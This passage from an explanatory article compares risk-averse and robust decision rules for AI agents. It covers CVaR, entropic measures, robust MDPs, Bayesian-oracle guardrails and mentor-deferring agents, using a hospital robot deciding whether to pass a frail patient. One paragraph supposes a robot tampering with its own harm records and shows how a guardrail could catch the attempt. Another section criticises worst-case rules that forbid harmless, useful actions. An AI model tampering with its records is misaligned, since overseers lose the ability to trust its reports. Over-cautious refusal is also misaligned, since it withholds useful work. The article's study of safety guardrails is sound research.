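**Monotonicity** requires that ρ(C) ≤ ρ(D) if C is never higher than D. This rules out scoring actions by the mean plus k times the standard deviation. Compare an action that always costs 1 with one that costs 1 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. The second is never worse and sometimes better. But its mean is 0.99 and its standard deviation is 0.0995, so with k = 1 it scores 1.09, and the agent chooses the first. A doctor following this rule would refuse a 1% chance of relieving a patient's pain, even with no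 downside, because it makes the result less predictable.

A smaller multiplier doesn't solve the problem. The agent rejects a chance q of avoiding the cost whenever q is below k²/(1 + k²), so with k = 0.1 it still rejects chances below about 1%. One repair is to use the *semideviation*, which counts only deviations above the mean. With k = 1, the second action then scores just under 1, so the agent accepts it.

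**Translation invariance.** Adding the same cost c to every outcome of an action raises its score by exactly c. A rule should have this property because a cost that the robot cannot affect should not change its choice. Ranking actions by their average squared cost violates it. The averages are 100 for PASS, 2.5 for DETOUR and 3.24 for WAIT, but if an unavoidable cost of 100 is added to all three actions, they become 10,300, 10,302.5 and 10,363.24, and PASS moves from last place to first.

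Other nonlinear cost scales have the same defect. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites a proof that only the plain average and the exponential function avoid it when the result is converted back to the original scale. This is a strong reason to prefer the entropic measure, which uses the exponential function, to measures based on other curves.

**Positive homogeneity** requires that multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. The entropic measure violates this axiom. Doubling every cost has the same effect on the ranking as doubling θ, so a change of units can move PASS from second place to last, as the table shows for θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02. A designer can prevent this by halving θ when the numbers double. The axiom is more controversial when the stakes really are twice as high, because it also forbids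 extra caution then.

**Subadditivity** requires that the score for two risks together not exceed the sum of their separate scores. Value at risk fails this requirement. One pass has a 95% value at risk of 0. Six independent passes have a 5.9% chance of at least one injury, so their combined value at risk is 100, although the six separate scores add up to 0. A hospital that approved each pass separately could therefore accept a total risk it would reject if it assessed all six together.

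Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all four axioms. So does Buchak's rule, if r gives improvements proportionally less weight as they become less likely, as p² does. Majumdar and Pavone recommend two further axioms: combining risks that always rise and fall together brings no benefit, and only the probabilities of the costs matter. They cite a theorem that the measures satisfying all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² is the average that weights each CVaR in proportion to its tail fraction.

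The case for these axioms is stronger in banking than in ethics. Majumdar and Pavone assume that costs are in money, so that a deposit can cover them, but a deposit cannot make up for a death. Monotonicity does not depend on that assumption. Positive homogeneity and subadditivity are easier to dispute, because someone might think that one accident with a hundred victims is worse than a hundred accidents with one victim each. The usual reply is to include that judgement in the ethical cost of the large accident rather than change the risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone also question whether subadditivity makes sense for tasks that a robot cannot perform separately, such as keeping its torso upright while looking at a target.

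### Plans that the agent would later abandon

Most risk-averse rules can give an agent a reason to abandon its plan just because time has passed, which never happens if the agent minimizes expected cost. Suppose the hospital robot sets out on a trip with a 5% chance of meeting a frail patient. If it meets nobody, the cost is 0. If it meets the patient, it has the usual three actions.

Before setting out, the robot calculates the CVaR of the worst 5% for each plan. If it plans to wait or take the detour, the worst 5% of trips are those on which it meets the patient, so the CVaR is the average cost of those trips, which is 1.8 for waiting and 1.5 for the detour. If it plans to pass, the chance of an injury is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and the CVaR is 0.0005 × 100/0.05 = 1.0, so passing is the best plan. But if the robot meets the patient and calculates the CVaR again, passing scores 20 and waiting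 scores 1.8, so it waits, even though its original plan already covered this situation.

A rule is *time-consistent* if the plan it recommends at the start remains the best one at every later point. The table compares the scores before the trip with the robot's later choice:

| Rule | PASS | DETOUR | WAIT | Best plan before the trip | Choice on meeting the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.090 | PASS | PASS |
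| CVaR of the worst 5% of trips | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | PASS | WAIT |
| Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.176 | PASS | DETOUR |
| Entropic, θ = 0.02 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.092 | DETOUR | DETOUR |

The agent can commit itself to the original plan and pass the patient, even though it now considers passing the worst action. It can recalculate and abandon the plan. Or it can predict before the trip that it will wait, which raises the CVaR from 1.0 to 1.8. It would then accept an extra certain cost of up to 0.8 for a device that forced it to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed worry about theories that depart from expected utility as Buchak's does. A related worry is that such agents sometimes refuse free information.

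The inconsistency can also make a plan look worse at the start than it does at any later point. Majumdar and Pavone describe a case with only one possible plan, whose first step can lead to either of two states. The CVaR is above the acceptable limit before the first step but within the limit afterwards, whichever state results.

Changing the tail fraction as events unfold can restore consistency. In the example, the robot would use 5% before the trip and 100% after meeting the patient, since this meeting already puts it in the worst 5% of trips. It would then minimize expected cost in the corridor and pass as planned. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a general result of this kind but notes that the right sequence of fractions is hard to derive. Shapiro and Li prove more broadly that, for any plan that no other plan beats in every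 circumstance, one can construct later risk measures that make it time-consistent. Because those measures are built to fit the plan, this consistency is no evidence that the plan is good.

### Risk measured afresh at each step

Another solution is to apply the risk measure separately at each step, working backwards as in the Bellman equations:

Score now = ρ(cost of the next step + score from then on)

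This is a *nested* risk measure. In the example, the robot first calculates each plan's CVaR in the corridor, which is 20 for PASS, 2 for DETOUR and 1.8 for WAIT. For each plan, it then applies CVaR to a 5% chance of that score and gets the same number. WAIT is therefore the best choice both before the trip and in the corridor. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that repeat one-step measures in this way.

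Consistency makes the score harder to interpret. The plan to pass has a nested score of 20, but its worst 5% of trips have an average cost of 1.0. The scores differ because the robot has taken the worst 5% of the worst 5%, which is the worst 0.25% of trips. With more steps, the nested score can far exceed any likely total cost. If a robot makes 100 independent passes, the worst 5% of runs have an average total cost of about 345, but the nested score is 100 × 20 = 2,000, equivalent to 20 injuries.

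The score also depends on how the designer divides events into steps. A single action with a 0.0005 chance of an injury has a CVaR of 1.0, while the two-stage trip with the same chance has a nested score of 20. A hospital could therefore make its robot more cautious just by splitting one uncertain event into two. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that almost all nested measures depend on more than the probabilities of the total cost. Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nested measures for decisions over time, but acknowledge that a single measure of the total cost is easier to understand.

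Shapiro and Li report that, among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the costs, only expected cost and the worst case give the same answer both ways. But the worst-case rule can let a careless plan tie for first place. If one branch of events leads to a cost of 100 whatever the agent does, harms below 100 in the other branches don't affect the ranking.

The entropic measure also gives the same answer both ways, which is possible because it is not coherent. It has its own Bellman equation:

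J(s) = min over a of (1/θ) × ln Σ P(s′|s,a) × e^(θ[C(s,a,s′) + J(s′)])

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) credits this equation to Howard and Matheson (1972). An agent can solve it backwards almost as easily as the ordinary version, and the resulting plan remains optimal in every later state.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that with discounting, the agent must adjust the exponential at each step, so its best action in the same state can depend on the time. In an example from *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), a risk-averse decision-maker chooses every other period between a gamble with an average reward of 2 and a safer one with an average of 1.4. The safer gamble is better at first, but the other is better from the next choice onwards because discounting has made the stakes smaller.

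A bigger problem for ethical costs is how fast the exponential grows. Suppose a death has a cost of 1,000. With θ = 0.02, a one in a million chance of a death has an expected cost of 0.001 but scores about 309, more than three times as much as the certain injury of a patient. The same θ gave a moderate result for an injury with a cost of 100, so a value of θ that seems reasonable for one grade of harm can be extreme for another.

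### Computing CVaR over the whole course

A designer who prefers to measure CVaR once, over the total cost, needs another way to calculate the best plan. The most reliable method uses an equivalent definition:

CVaR = min over q of { q + E[max(0, C − q)]/α }

For any fixed threshold q, this is an expected-cost problem in which only the part of the total above q counts. The agent can solve it by including the cost so far as an extra variable in the state, as with other costs that depend on the path, and then repeating the calculation for different values of q. This can make the calculation very large. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that the extra variable is unnecessary when the agent only decides when to stop and the result depends only on the state and time at which it stops.

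The *dual decomposition* replaces the accumulated cost with a number between 0 and 1. It instead describes CVaR as the highest expected cost an imaginary adversary could produce by changing the probabilities. With α = 0.05, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20, as long as the total remains 1. The true probabilities are still known, and the adversary is only a way to calculate the average of the tail. Similar mathematics applies when the probabilities are uncertain.

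The adversary can spread its changes over several steps. When it multiplies the probability of a successor state by some factor, the tail fraction in that state, called the *risk level*, changes by the same factor. On the hospital trip, the adversary multiplies the 5% chance of meeting the patient by 20, which makes the meeting certain. This raises the risk level from 0.05 to 1, so the adversary can't change any probabilities in the corridor, and PASS has its ordinary expected cost of 1.0 there.

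In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method in which the agent, again working backwards, finds the best action for every combination of state and risk level. Several later methods used it, including one for planning the movements of automated vehicles.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method can fail however finely it divides the risk levels. Its counterexample, restated as costs, has two equally likely states. In one, the cost is always 90. In the other, the agent can accept a certain cost of 100 or take a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The aim is to minimize the CVaR, here the average cost over the worst half of outcomes. This is 100 with the certain cost and (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114 with the gamble. The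 best possible result is therefore 100, but the method reports 96.

The error arises because the method lets the agent respond to the adversary. If the adversary makes the second state more than 60% likely, the risk level there rises above 0.6, and the calculation switches from the certain cost to the gamble, which has a lower calculated cost at that level. A real agent must commit to one action in that state, and the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for that action. Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition works for value at risk, and that their counterexample does not affect methods that track the accumulated cost.

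Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found the general cause of the failure. They examined the simpler task of calculating the CVaR of a given policy whose actions depend on the risk level. They proved that, when outcomes are measured as costs, the decomposition never overestimates the policy's true CVaR but can underestimate it.

They also proved that the estimate is correct exactly when every sequence of events can be assigned a risk level so that the levels reproduce the adversary's worst choice of probabilities, obey the adversary's limit at each step, and lead the policy to take the actions it really takes. In one example, the worst case requires a risk level of 1 in one state, but the policy takes the relevant action there only at levels of 0.5 or below. No assignment can satisfy both conditions, so the estimate is wrong.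 If a policy depends only on the state and not on the risk level, this conflict cannot arise and the estimate is always correct.

The main attraction of the decomposition was that one calculation would produce the best policy for every initial tail fraction. Godbout and Durand's last result is a two-step problem in which no policy based only on the state and the risk level is best for every fraction. Initial fractions of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with the same risk level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. A better algorithm could not solve this, because such a policy cannot distinguish the three cases.

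They advise designers to choose the initial fraction and then train a separate policy for it. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions and policies that do not choose at random, and they do not show how often the errors occur in practice. But the errors matter for ethical decisions because they can only make a plan look safer than it is. A designer who uses the decomposition should therefore simulate the finished policy many times and calculate the average cost of the worst runs directly.

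## Rules for when the probabilities themselves are uncertain

The risk measures in the previous section take the transition model as given. But after three injuries in 300 trials of PASS, the engineers have a range of plausible models, with injury probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.029. A robot can be neutral about risk within each model and still be cautious about which model is right. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls such a decision maker "risk neutral but ambiguity averse".

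The robot first works out the expected cost of each action under each model. It then needs a rule for combining the results. A Bayesian robot averages them, weighting each model by its probability given the data. It needs a *prior*, which is a set of probabilities for the models before any data arrive. If the prior treats every injury probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after k injuries in n trials:

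Average probability of injury = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Here that is 4/302 = 0.0132, so PASS has an expected cost of 1.32 and stays first.

A robust robot ranks each action by its highest expected cost across the models in its set. If the set is the 95% confidence interval, PASS has a cost of 2.9 and ranks last. A robot can also use a percentile of the expected costs, or their CVaR, which here averages over the worst fraction of models instead of the worst fraction of outcomes. DETOUR and WAIT keep their expected costs of 1.5 and 1.8 under every rule.

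| Rule | Cost of PASS | Rank of PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the 95% interval | 0.2 | First |
| Average over models, uniform prior | 1.32 | First |
| 95th percentile of models | 2.6 | Last |
| Worst model in the 95% interval | 2.9 | Last |
| CVaR of the worst 5% of models | 3.0 | Last |

A percentile rule ranks PASS first up to about the 66th percentile, second up to about the 79th, and last above that. With CVaR, PASS ranks first only if the tail covers more than about 82% of the models.

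Averaging gives no extra weight to uncertainty. PASS gets the same score whether the injury probability is known to be exactly 0.0132 or is an average based on only 300 trials. Anyone who thinks weak evidence calls for more caution than strong evidence will object. The prior can also determine which action ranks first. Suppose experience with similar robots justifies a prior equivalent to 100 earlier trials with four injuries. The average injury probability is then 7/400 = 0.0175, so PASS has an expected ethical cost of 1.75 and DETOUR ranks first.

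### How the set of models determines the caution

A *robust MDP* replaces the single transition model with an *uncertainty set* of models, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* suggests building the set from confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities, whose widths depend on how often the agent has observed each transition.

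The designer still has to choose the confidence level, and it makes a large difference:

| Confidence level | Highest injury probability in the set | Cost of PASS | Rank of PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.017 | 1.7 | Second |
| 80% | 0.022 | 2.2 | Last |
| 95% | 0.029 | 2.9 | Last |
| 99% | 0.036 | 3.6 | Last |

PASS would stay first only at a confidence level below about 32%. A set with a single model gives the ordinary expected cost, and a set with every possible model gives PASS a cost of 100. How cautious a robust rule is therefore depends on the set, so calling a robot "robust" explains little unless the designer also describes the set.

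For plans with several steps, the usual method imagines an adversary who picks the worst plausible probabilities separately for each state and action. This assumption is called *rectangularity*. It allows the agent to work backwards with a modified Bellman equation:

J(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′|s,a) × [C(s,a,s′) + J(s′)]

Here P ranges over the plausible probabilities for that state and action. Without such an assumption, even calculating the worst-case cost of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time.

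Rectangularity can make the agent more cautious than the evidence warrants. Suppose a robot passes 100 patients, each in a different place, and each place has an estimated injury probability of 0.01 with an upper limit of 0.029. The adversary sets all 100 probabilities to 0.029, which gives 2.9 expected injuries. If the estimation errors are unrelated, they would almost never all be this large in the same direction. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes a milder set, called "lightning does not strike twice", which lets at most K of the probabilities differ from their estimates. With K = 5, the worst case is 95 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.029 = 1.095 expected injuries.

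The milder set is wrong if the errors have a common cause, for example if the engineers tested the robot only on steady volunteers. It is also harder to use, because the planning method has to include the number of departures so far in the state. The method assumes that the agent can observe which probabilities applied at each earlier step, but a real robot sees only whether a patient came to harm.

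### CVaR as a worst case over models

CVaR comes from known probabilities, but the imaginary adversary of the dual decomposition, who may multiply any probability by up to 1/α, makes it a worst case over a set of models as well. The adversary does the most damage by multiplying the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until they add up to 1. The worst fraction α of outcomes then makes up the whole distribution, and its average is the CVaR. In symbols:

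CVaR = max over P′ of Σ P′(s′) × C(s′), with P′(s′) ≤ P(s′)/α for every s′

Choosing a tail fraction therefore amounts to choosing how much error in the probabilities to allow for. If α is 0.345, the adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 2.9. PASS has an estimated injury probability of 0.01, so its CVaR is then 2.9, the same as its worst-case cost over the 95% interval.

The two rules still rank the actions differently. The CVaR adversary can also make the long detour certain, even though its probability of one half was not in doubt. DETOUR then scores 2.0, and WAIT ranks first with 1.8. Under the robust rule, DETOUR still scores 1.5 and ranks first. CVaR treats every probability as equally uncertain, while a robust set can be wider where data are scarcer. CVaR also cannot account for an outcome that the model leaves out, because multiplying that outcome's probability of zero by 2.9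 still gives zero. A robust set can include such an outcome if the designer has thought of it.

The entropic measure has a similar interpretation, except that the adversary's changes to the probabilities are penalized instead of limited. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the changed and original probabilities, divided by θ. For PASS with θ = 0.02, the adversary does best by raising the injury probability to 6.9%. The expected cost is then 6.9, and subtracting the penalty of 3.8 gives 3.1, the score in the previous section.

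Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended the equivalence to many steps. They proved that the CVaR of the total cost equals the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by multiplying the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any path is at most 1/α.

On the hospital trip, an adversary with a budget of 20 uses all of it to make the meeting with the patient certain. A rectangular adversary gets a new factor of 20 at every step, so it can also raise the injury probability to 20%. This gives the nested CVaR of 20, which Chow and colleagues call very conservative because the worst can happen at each step.

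Their planning method can be too cautious. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) explains that the adversary gives some lucky events a probability of zero. If one of them happens anyway, the method no longer limits the adversary, so the agent plans for the worst possible outcome despite its good luck. The paper's remedy is to optimize expected value in those cases, which leaves the CVaR of the whole plan unchanged. The method can also err in the other direction. The decomposition error that Hau and colleagues found can make it choose an inferior action, with no limit on how much worse that action's CVaR is. This error affects the planning method, not the equivalence between CVaR and robustness.

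### A model fixed once or redrawn at each step

Averaging over models raises a further question only when there is more than one action, which is whether the unknown probability stays the same at every step, for example because it comes from a design flaw in the robot, or changes between steps, for example because it depends on how wet the floor is.

Suppose the robot will pass 100 patients, and the engineers have the uniform prior and the data from 300 trials. The expected number of injuries is 1.32 whether the probability of injury is fixed or redrawn independently for each pass. If it is redrawn, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 0.0132)¹⁰⁰, or 74%. If it is fixed, the engineers must average the chance of 100 safe passes over all the models, and the chance of at least one injury is 68%. This chance is lower because injuries cluster when the model is fixed, since a robot that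 is unusually dangerous on one pass is unusually dangerous on all of them.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that this difference can make the Bellman equation fail. In terms of costs, a patient's pain has a cost of 1 at each step and continues to the next step with probability X, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The discount factor is 0.5.

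If X is redrawn at each step, the agent can replace it with its average of 0.5, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.33. If X is fixed, the expected total is the average of 1/(1 − 0.5X), which is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. This total does not satisfy the Bellman equation, because 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.39 is about 1.35, not 1.39.

The Bellman equation fails because continued pain is evidence that X is high. After the pain has continued once, the average value of X rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the equation uses 1/2 every time because the state records only that the patient is in pain.

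### Which rules allow step-by-step planning

Benyamine and colleagues went on to determine which rules for combining models are compatible with the Bellman equations. In their framework, the agent calculates the expected cost of a policy under each model and then applies a risk measure to those expected costs. The table shows when the equations hold:

| Rule across models | Model fixed once | Model redrawn at each step |
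|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Best case | Yes | Yes |
| Average | No | Yes |
| Percentile, CVaR or entropic | No | No |

The theorem also excludes every other rule that meets these conditions. A rule's score must depend only on the probability distribution of the expected costs, and it must not improve when a policy's cost rises under every model. The rule must also distinguish between some policies. The Bellman equations must hold for all problems with finite lists of states and actions, discounted costs, independent uncertainty in different states and a convex set of models, meaning any mixture of two plausible models is also plausible.

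The proof first uses a simple problem to show that the rule must have two properties. Doubling every cost must double the score, which excludes the entropic measure. The score for the sum of two independent costs must equal the sum of their separate scores, which excludes CVaR. For example, if two independent costs are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the worst half of each averages 0.75, so the separate scores add up to 1.5. The worst half of their total averages only 1.33, because the two costs are not always high together. A known theorem then implies that any remaining rule is a mixture of entropic measures, and the doubling property leaves only mixtures of the average, the worst case and the best case. A final step shows that the rule must be exactly one of these three.

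A second version of the theorem replaces the condition about rising costs with a requirement that small changes in the distribution cause only small changes in the score. This excludes scoring by the worst or best case, since a tiny probability of a terrible model can change the worst case completely. The average is the only rule that remains, and it remains only if the model is redrawn at each step.

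A designer can still use a percentile or CVaR across models despite the theorem. The agent can add information to the state, measure risk afresh at each step, or search directly for a good policy. But these methods can take much more computation. Finding the best policy is NP-hard both for the average over fixed models and for a percentile. This difficulty helps explain why researchers so often choose robust planning, but ease of computation is not a moral reason to plan for the worst case.

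### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a safety check that combines Bayesian weights with a worst case. A *guardrail* estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a limit. Each *theory* τ is a possible account of how the world works. When a theory is a transition model, its probability of harm is a sum over successor states:

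P(harm | s,a,τ) = Σ P_τ(s′|s,a) × P(harm | s′)

This is the expected-cost formula with an ethical cost between 0 and 1 for each successor state.

They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions lets the majority outweigh the correct one. Using the prediction of most harm is always safe, but it allows any theory, however far-fetched, to rule out an action. Their propositions therefore ignore or give less weight to theories that the data make implausible.

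Proposition 3.3 selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The *posterior* is a theory's probability after the agent has taken the data into account. Once the agent has enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the selected theory's figure. The proposition assumes:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
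- The theories form a countable list, and no two make identical predictions about the data.
- The true theory is on the list, with a prior probability above zero.

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. Any other theory with a higher product of probability and predicted harm must then predict more harm, because its probability is lower. But the proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough.

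Proposition 4.5 drops the assumptions that the observations are independent and that the theories are distinct. The agent ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction κ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If κ is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability given by any theory the agent keeps, for any action it considers.

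For example, suppose the engineers consider four theories about PASS, with injury probabilities of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and equal priors. After three injuries in 300 trials, the posteriors are 28%, 50%, 19% and 3%. The results depend on κ:

| κ | Theories kept | Bound on injury probability | Cost of PASS at the bound | Guaranteed probability that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.005, 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | None |
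| 0.1 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.0 | About 60% |
| 0.01 | All four | 0.03 | 3.0 | About 96% |

A strong guarantee requires keeping every theory on this short list, so this becomes the ordinary worst-case rule. Applying Proposition 3.3 would select the theory with a probability of 0.01. If the true probability were 0.02, that bound would be too low, because 300 trials would not be enough data.

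The cautious set might also help with a robot that can tamper with its own records. One theory could predict when harm occurs, and another could predict when somebody records it. The two fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so a small enough κ keeps both in the set. If the theory about actual harm predicts harm from tampering, the guardrail could reject the robot's first attempt to tamper.

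### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated "bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. They ran 10,000 episodes, each with ten available actions and up to 25 steps. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of those features that also appeared in a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory. If any reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended in "death", so the most rewarding actions were the most dangerous. The episode also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten actions.

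| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| True probability of harm, which a real agent would not know | Almost no deaths with a strict limit, but many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Average over theories | No deaths with a strict limit; frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true probability when the limit was looser |
| Proposition 4.5, κ close to 1 | Few rejections and many deaths, with more reward up to a point |
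| Proposition 4.5, middling κ | Similar to averaging, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with less reward |
| Proposition 4.5, κ close to 0 | Almost every action rejected, with few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low κ |

The many deaths at a limit of 0.1 are to be expected, even with perfect knowledge, because an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

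When κ was close to 0, where the guarantee is strong, the cautious rule refused nearly everything, even with a loose limit on harm. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires κ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With a large κ, the rule usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. Proposition 3.3's assumptions did not hold in this test, because the agent's choices changed as it learned and different lists could make the same predictions.

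The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a simple average with a strict limit. But it covered only one artificial problem, and its prior was correct by design. A worst-case rule should be most useful when the prior is wrong, a case the experiment did not test.

### When caution forbids too much

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they forbid harmless and useful actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, noting that some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm where there is none. In the corridor, the robust rule prevents the robot from passing when it is dangerous, but doesn't account for the almost equally serious mistake of taking the detour when passing is safe. The robot also never passes anyone under this rule, so its interval never narrows.

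One reply is that the agent should gather information before it settles on a policy. With the uniform prior, PASS has an average cost of 1.32. If the engineers could find the true probability without endangering anyone, the robot would pass when the probability was below 0.015 and take the detour otherwise. This would lower the average cost by about 0.19 per encounter. Over 1,000 encounters the reduction would be about 190, almost the cost of two injuries, which could justify a long series of tests with weighted dummies.

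Robust agents can benefit from learning too. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* has an example equivalent to a robot choosing between two lifts, one of which never works. Suppose each wrong choice has a cost of 1 and the robot makes ten trips. If it has to follow the same rule on every trip, the lowest expected cost it can guarantee is 5, which it achieves by tossing a coin each time. If it can remember what happened, it can toss a coin for the first trip and then use whichever lift works, which lowers the expected cost to 0.5. But this benefit depends on the set of models. If the set also includes a model in which each lift is equally likely to fail on every trip, remembering doesn't help in the worst case, and the lowest expected cost the robot can guarantee is 5 again.

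Another reply is to let someone else try the unfamiliar actions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that averages over models but is pessimistic about anything new. Its actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but its models allow rewards as low as −L. Once the agent expects high rewards, it sees that an unfamiliar action could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a lot.

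This agent hands control to a *mentor*, a trusted person or program, whenever it predicts a value of −1 or less. It also starts following a mentor at random times to learn from what the mentor does. The probability of starting is t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost all steps. They also prove that its own optimizing policy will not be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently short computer program could detect. A hospital robot of this kind would not pass a frail patient in a new way until a mentor had passed one that way.

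The guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's models, and the agent is only as safe as its mentors. The design is also idealized, because it relies on a method that no computer can carry out exactly. More pessimism also weakens the performance guarantee, because the limit on how far the agent can fall short of its mentors grows roughly with the square of L.

A third approach measures the harm of acting against the harm of doing nothing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use the average over theories instead of the most cautious one, and add a safety margin. Their guardrail withholds an AI system's answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far:

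Increase = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[q/(1 − q)]

Here p is the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, and q is the probability of harm if it abstains. Designers set the limit low enough to allow for errors in the estimates.

In the corridor example, the result of this comparison depends on how urgent the medicine is. If passing has a 1% chance of causing serious harm and waiting has a 0.5% chance, passing raises the log-odds of harm by 0.70. If the medicine is so urgent that waiting has a 1.2% chance, passing lowers the log-odds, and the guardrail allows it.

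The paper's analysis assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice. According to the paper, the limit needs separate treatment where abstaining is itself risky. The safety argument also uses the averaged probabilities as its standard, so it does not cover dangers that the data do not reveal.

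## Absolute prohibitions and judging a choice in hindsight

The rules for uncertain probabilities still treat an injury as a cost to compare with other costs. Some moral theories instead contain absolute prohibitions, which forbid a kind of act whatever its consequences. Kant held that people must always keep their promises, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. But a jury is never certain that a defendant is guilty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply a prohibition when an agent is unsure whether an act would violate it:

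- Forbid every act that has any probability of being a violation.
- Forbid only acts that are certain to be violations.
- Forbid acts whose probability of being a violation is above a threshold, such as 1%.

Forbidding any risk would rule out almost everything. Nearly any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten, and no court could punish anybody. In the corridor example, a ban on any risk of injury leaves WAIT and DETOUR only because the example assigns them no risk. In practice, even a robot that is standing still could injure someone who trips over it.

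Forbidding only certain violations has the opposite fault. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.

A threshold avoids both extremes, but any particular number seems arbitrary. Several risks below the threshold can also add up to one above it.

### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this problem of combined risks to argue against absolute prohibitions. In their example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a separate group of ten people. A rescuer with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The rescuer holds a moral theory on which one should kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but must never kill anyone who endangers others innocently.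 Each skier has the same independent probability p of being innocent.

Suppose the threshold is 10% and p is 8%. Then:

- Probability that shooting one skier kills an innocent person: 0.08
- Probability that shooting both kills at least one innocent person: 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² = 0.1536

The theory permits the rescuer to shoot the first skier, and permits the rescuer to shoot the second, but forbids shooting both.

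A defender could say that the threshold applies to each shot separately, so the rescuer may fire twice. Jackson and Smith then suppose that the rescuer could kill both skiers with a single bullet. That single act would carry a 15% risk, which the theory forbids. But it seems implausible that the number of bullets matters when the same people would live or die.

Two acts that are acceptable on their own are sometimes unacceptable together because doing one changes the reasons for doing the other. In an example from Huemer, cutting either of two wires will defuse a bomb, but cutting both will set it off. The skier case is different because shooting one skier doesn't affect the reasons for shooting the other.

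A 1.5% limit on the hospital robot's risk of injury would likewise permit either of two passes but not both, since their combined risk is 1.99%. Expected cost avoids this problem because expected costs add. Two passes have an expected cost of 2.0 and two detours have an expected cost of 3.0, so passing is still better when the robot faces the choice twice.

### Whose risks to add together

One reply is to accept that earlier risks count, so a rescuer who has shot one skier has used up most of the permitted risk and may not shoot the other. Huemer objects that no criminal justice system could meet this standard. Suppose courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was 1 in 100,000, which is a thousandth of the risk a 1% threshold allows. Over a million such convictions, the probability of punishing at least one innocent person would still be above 99.99%.

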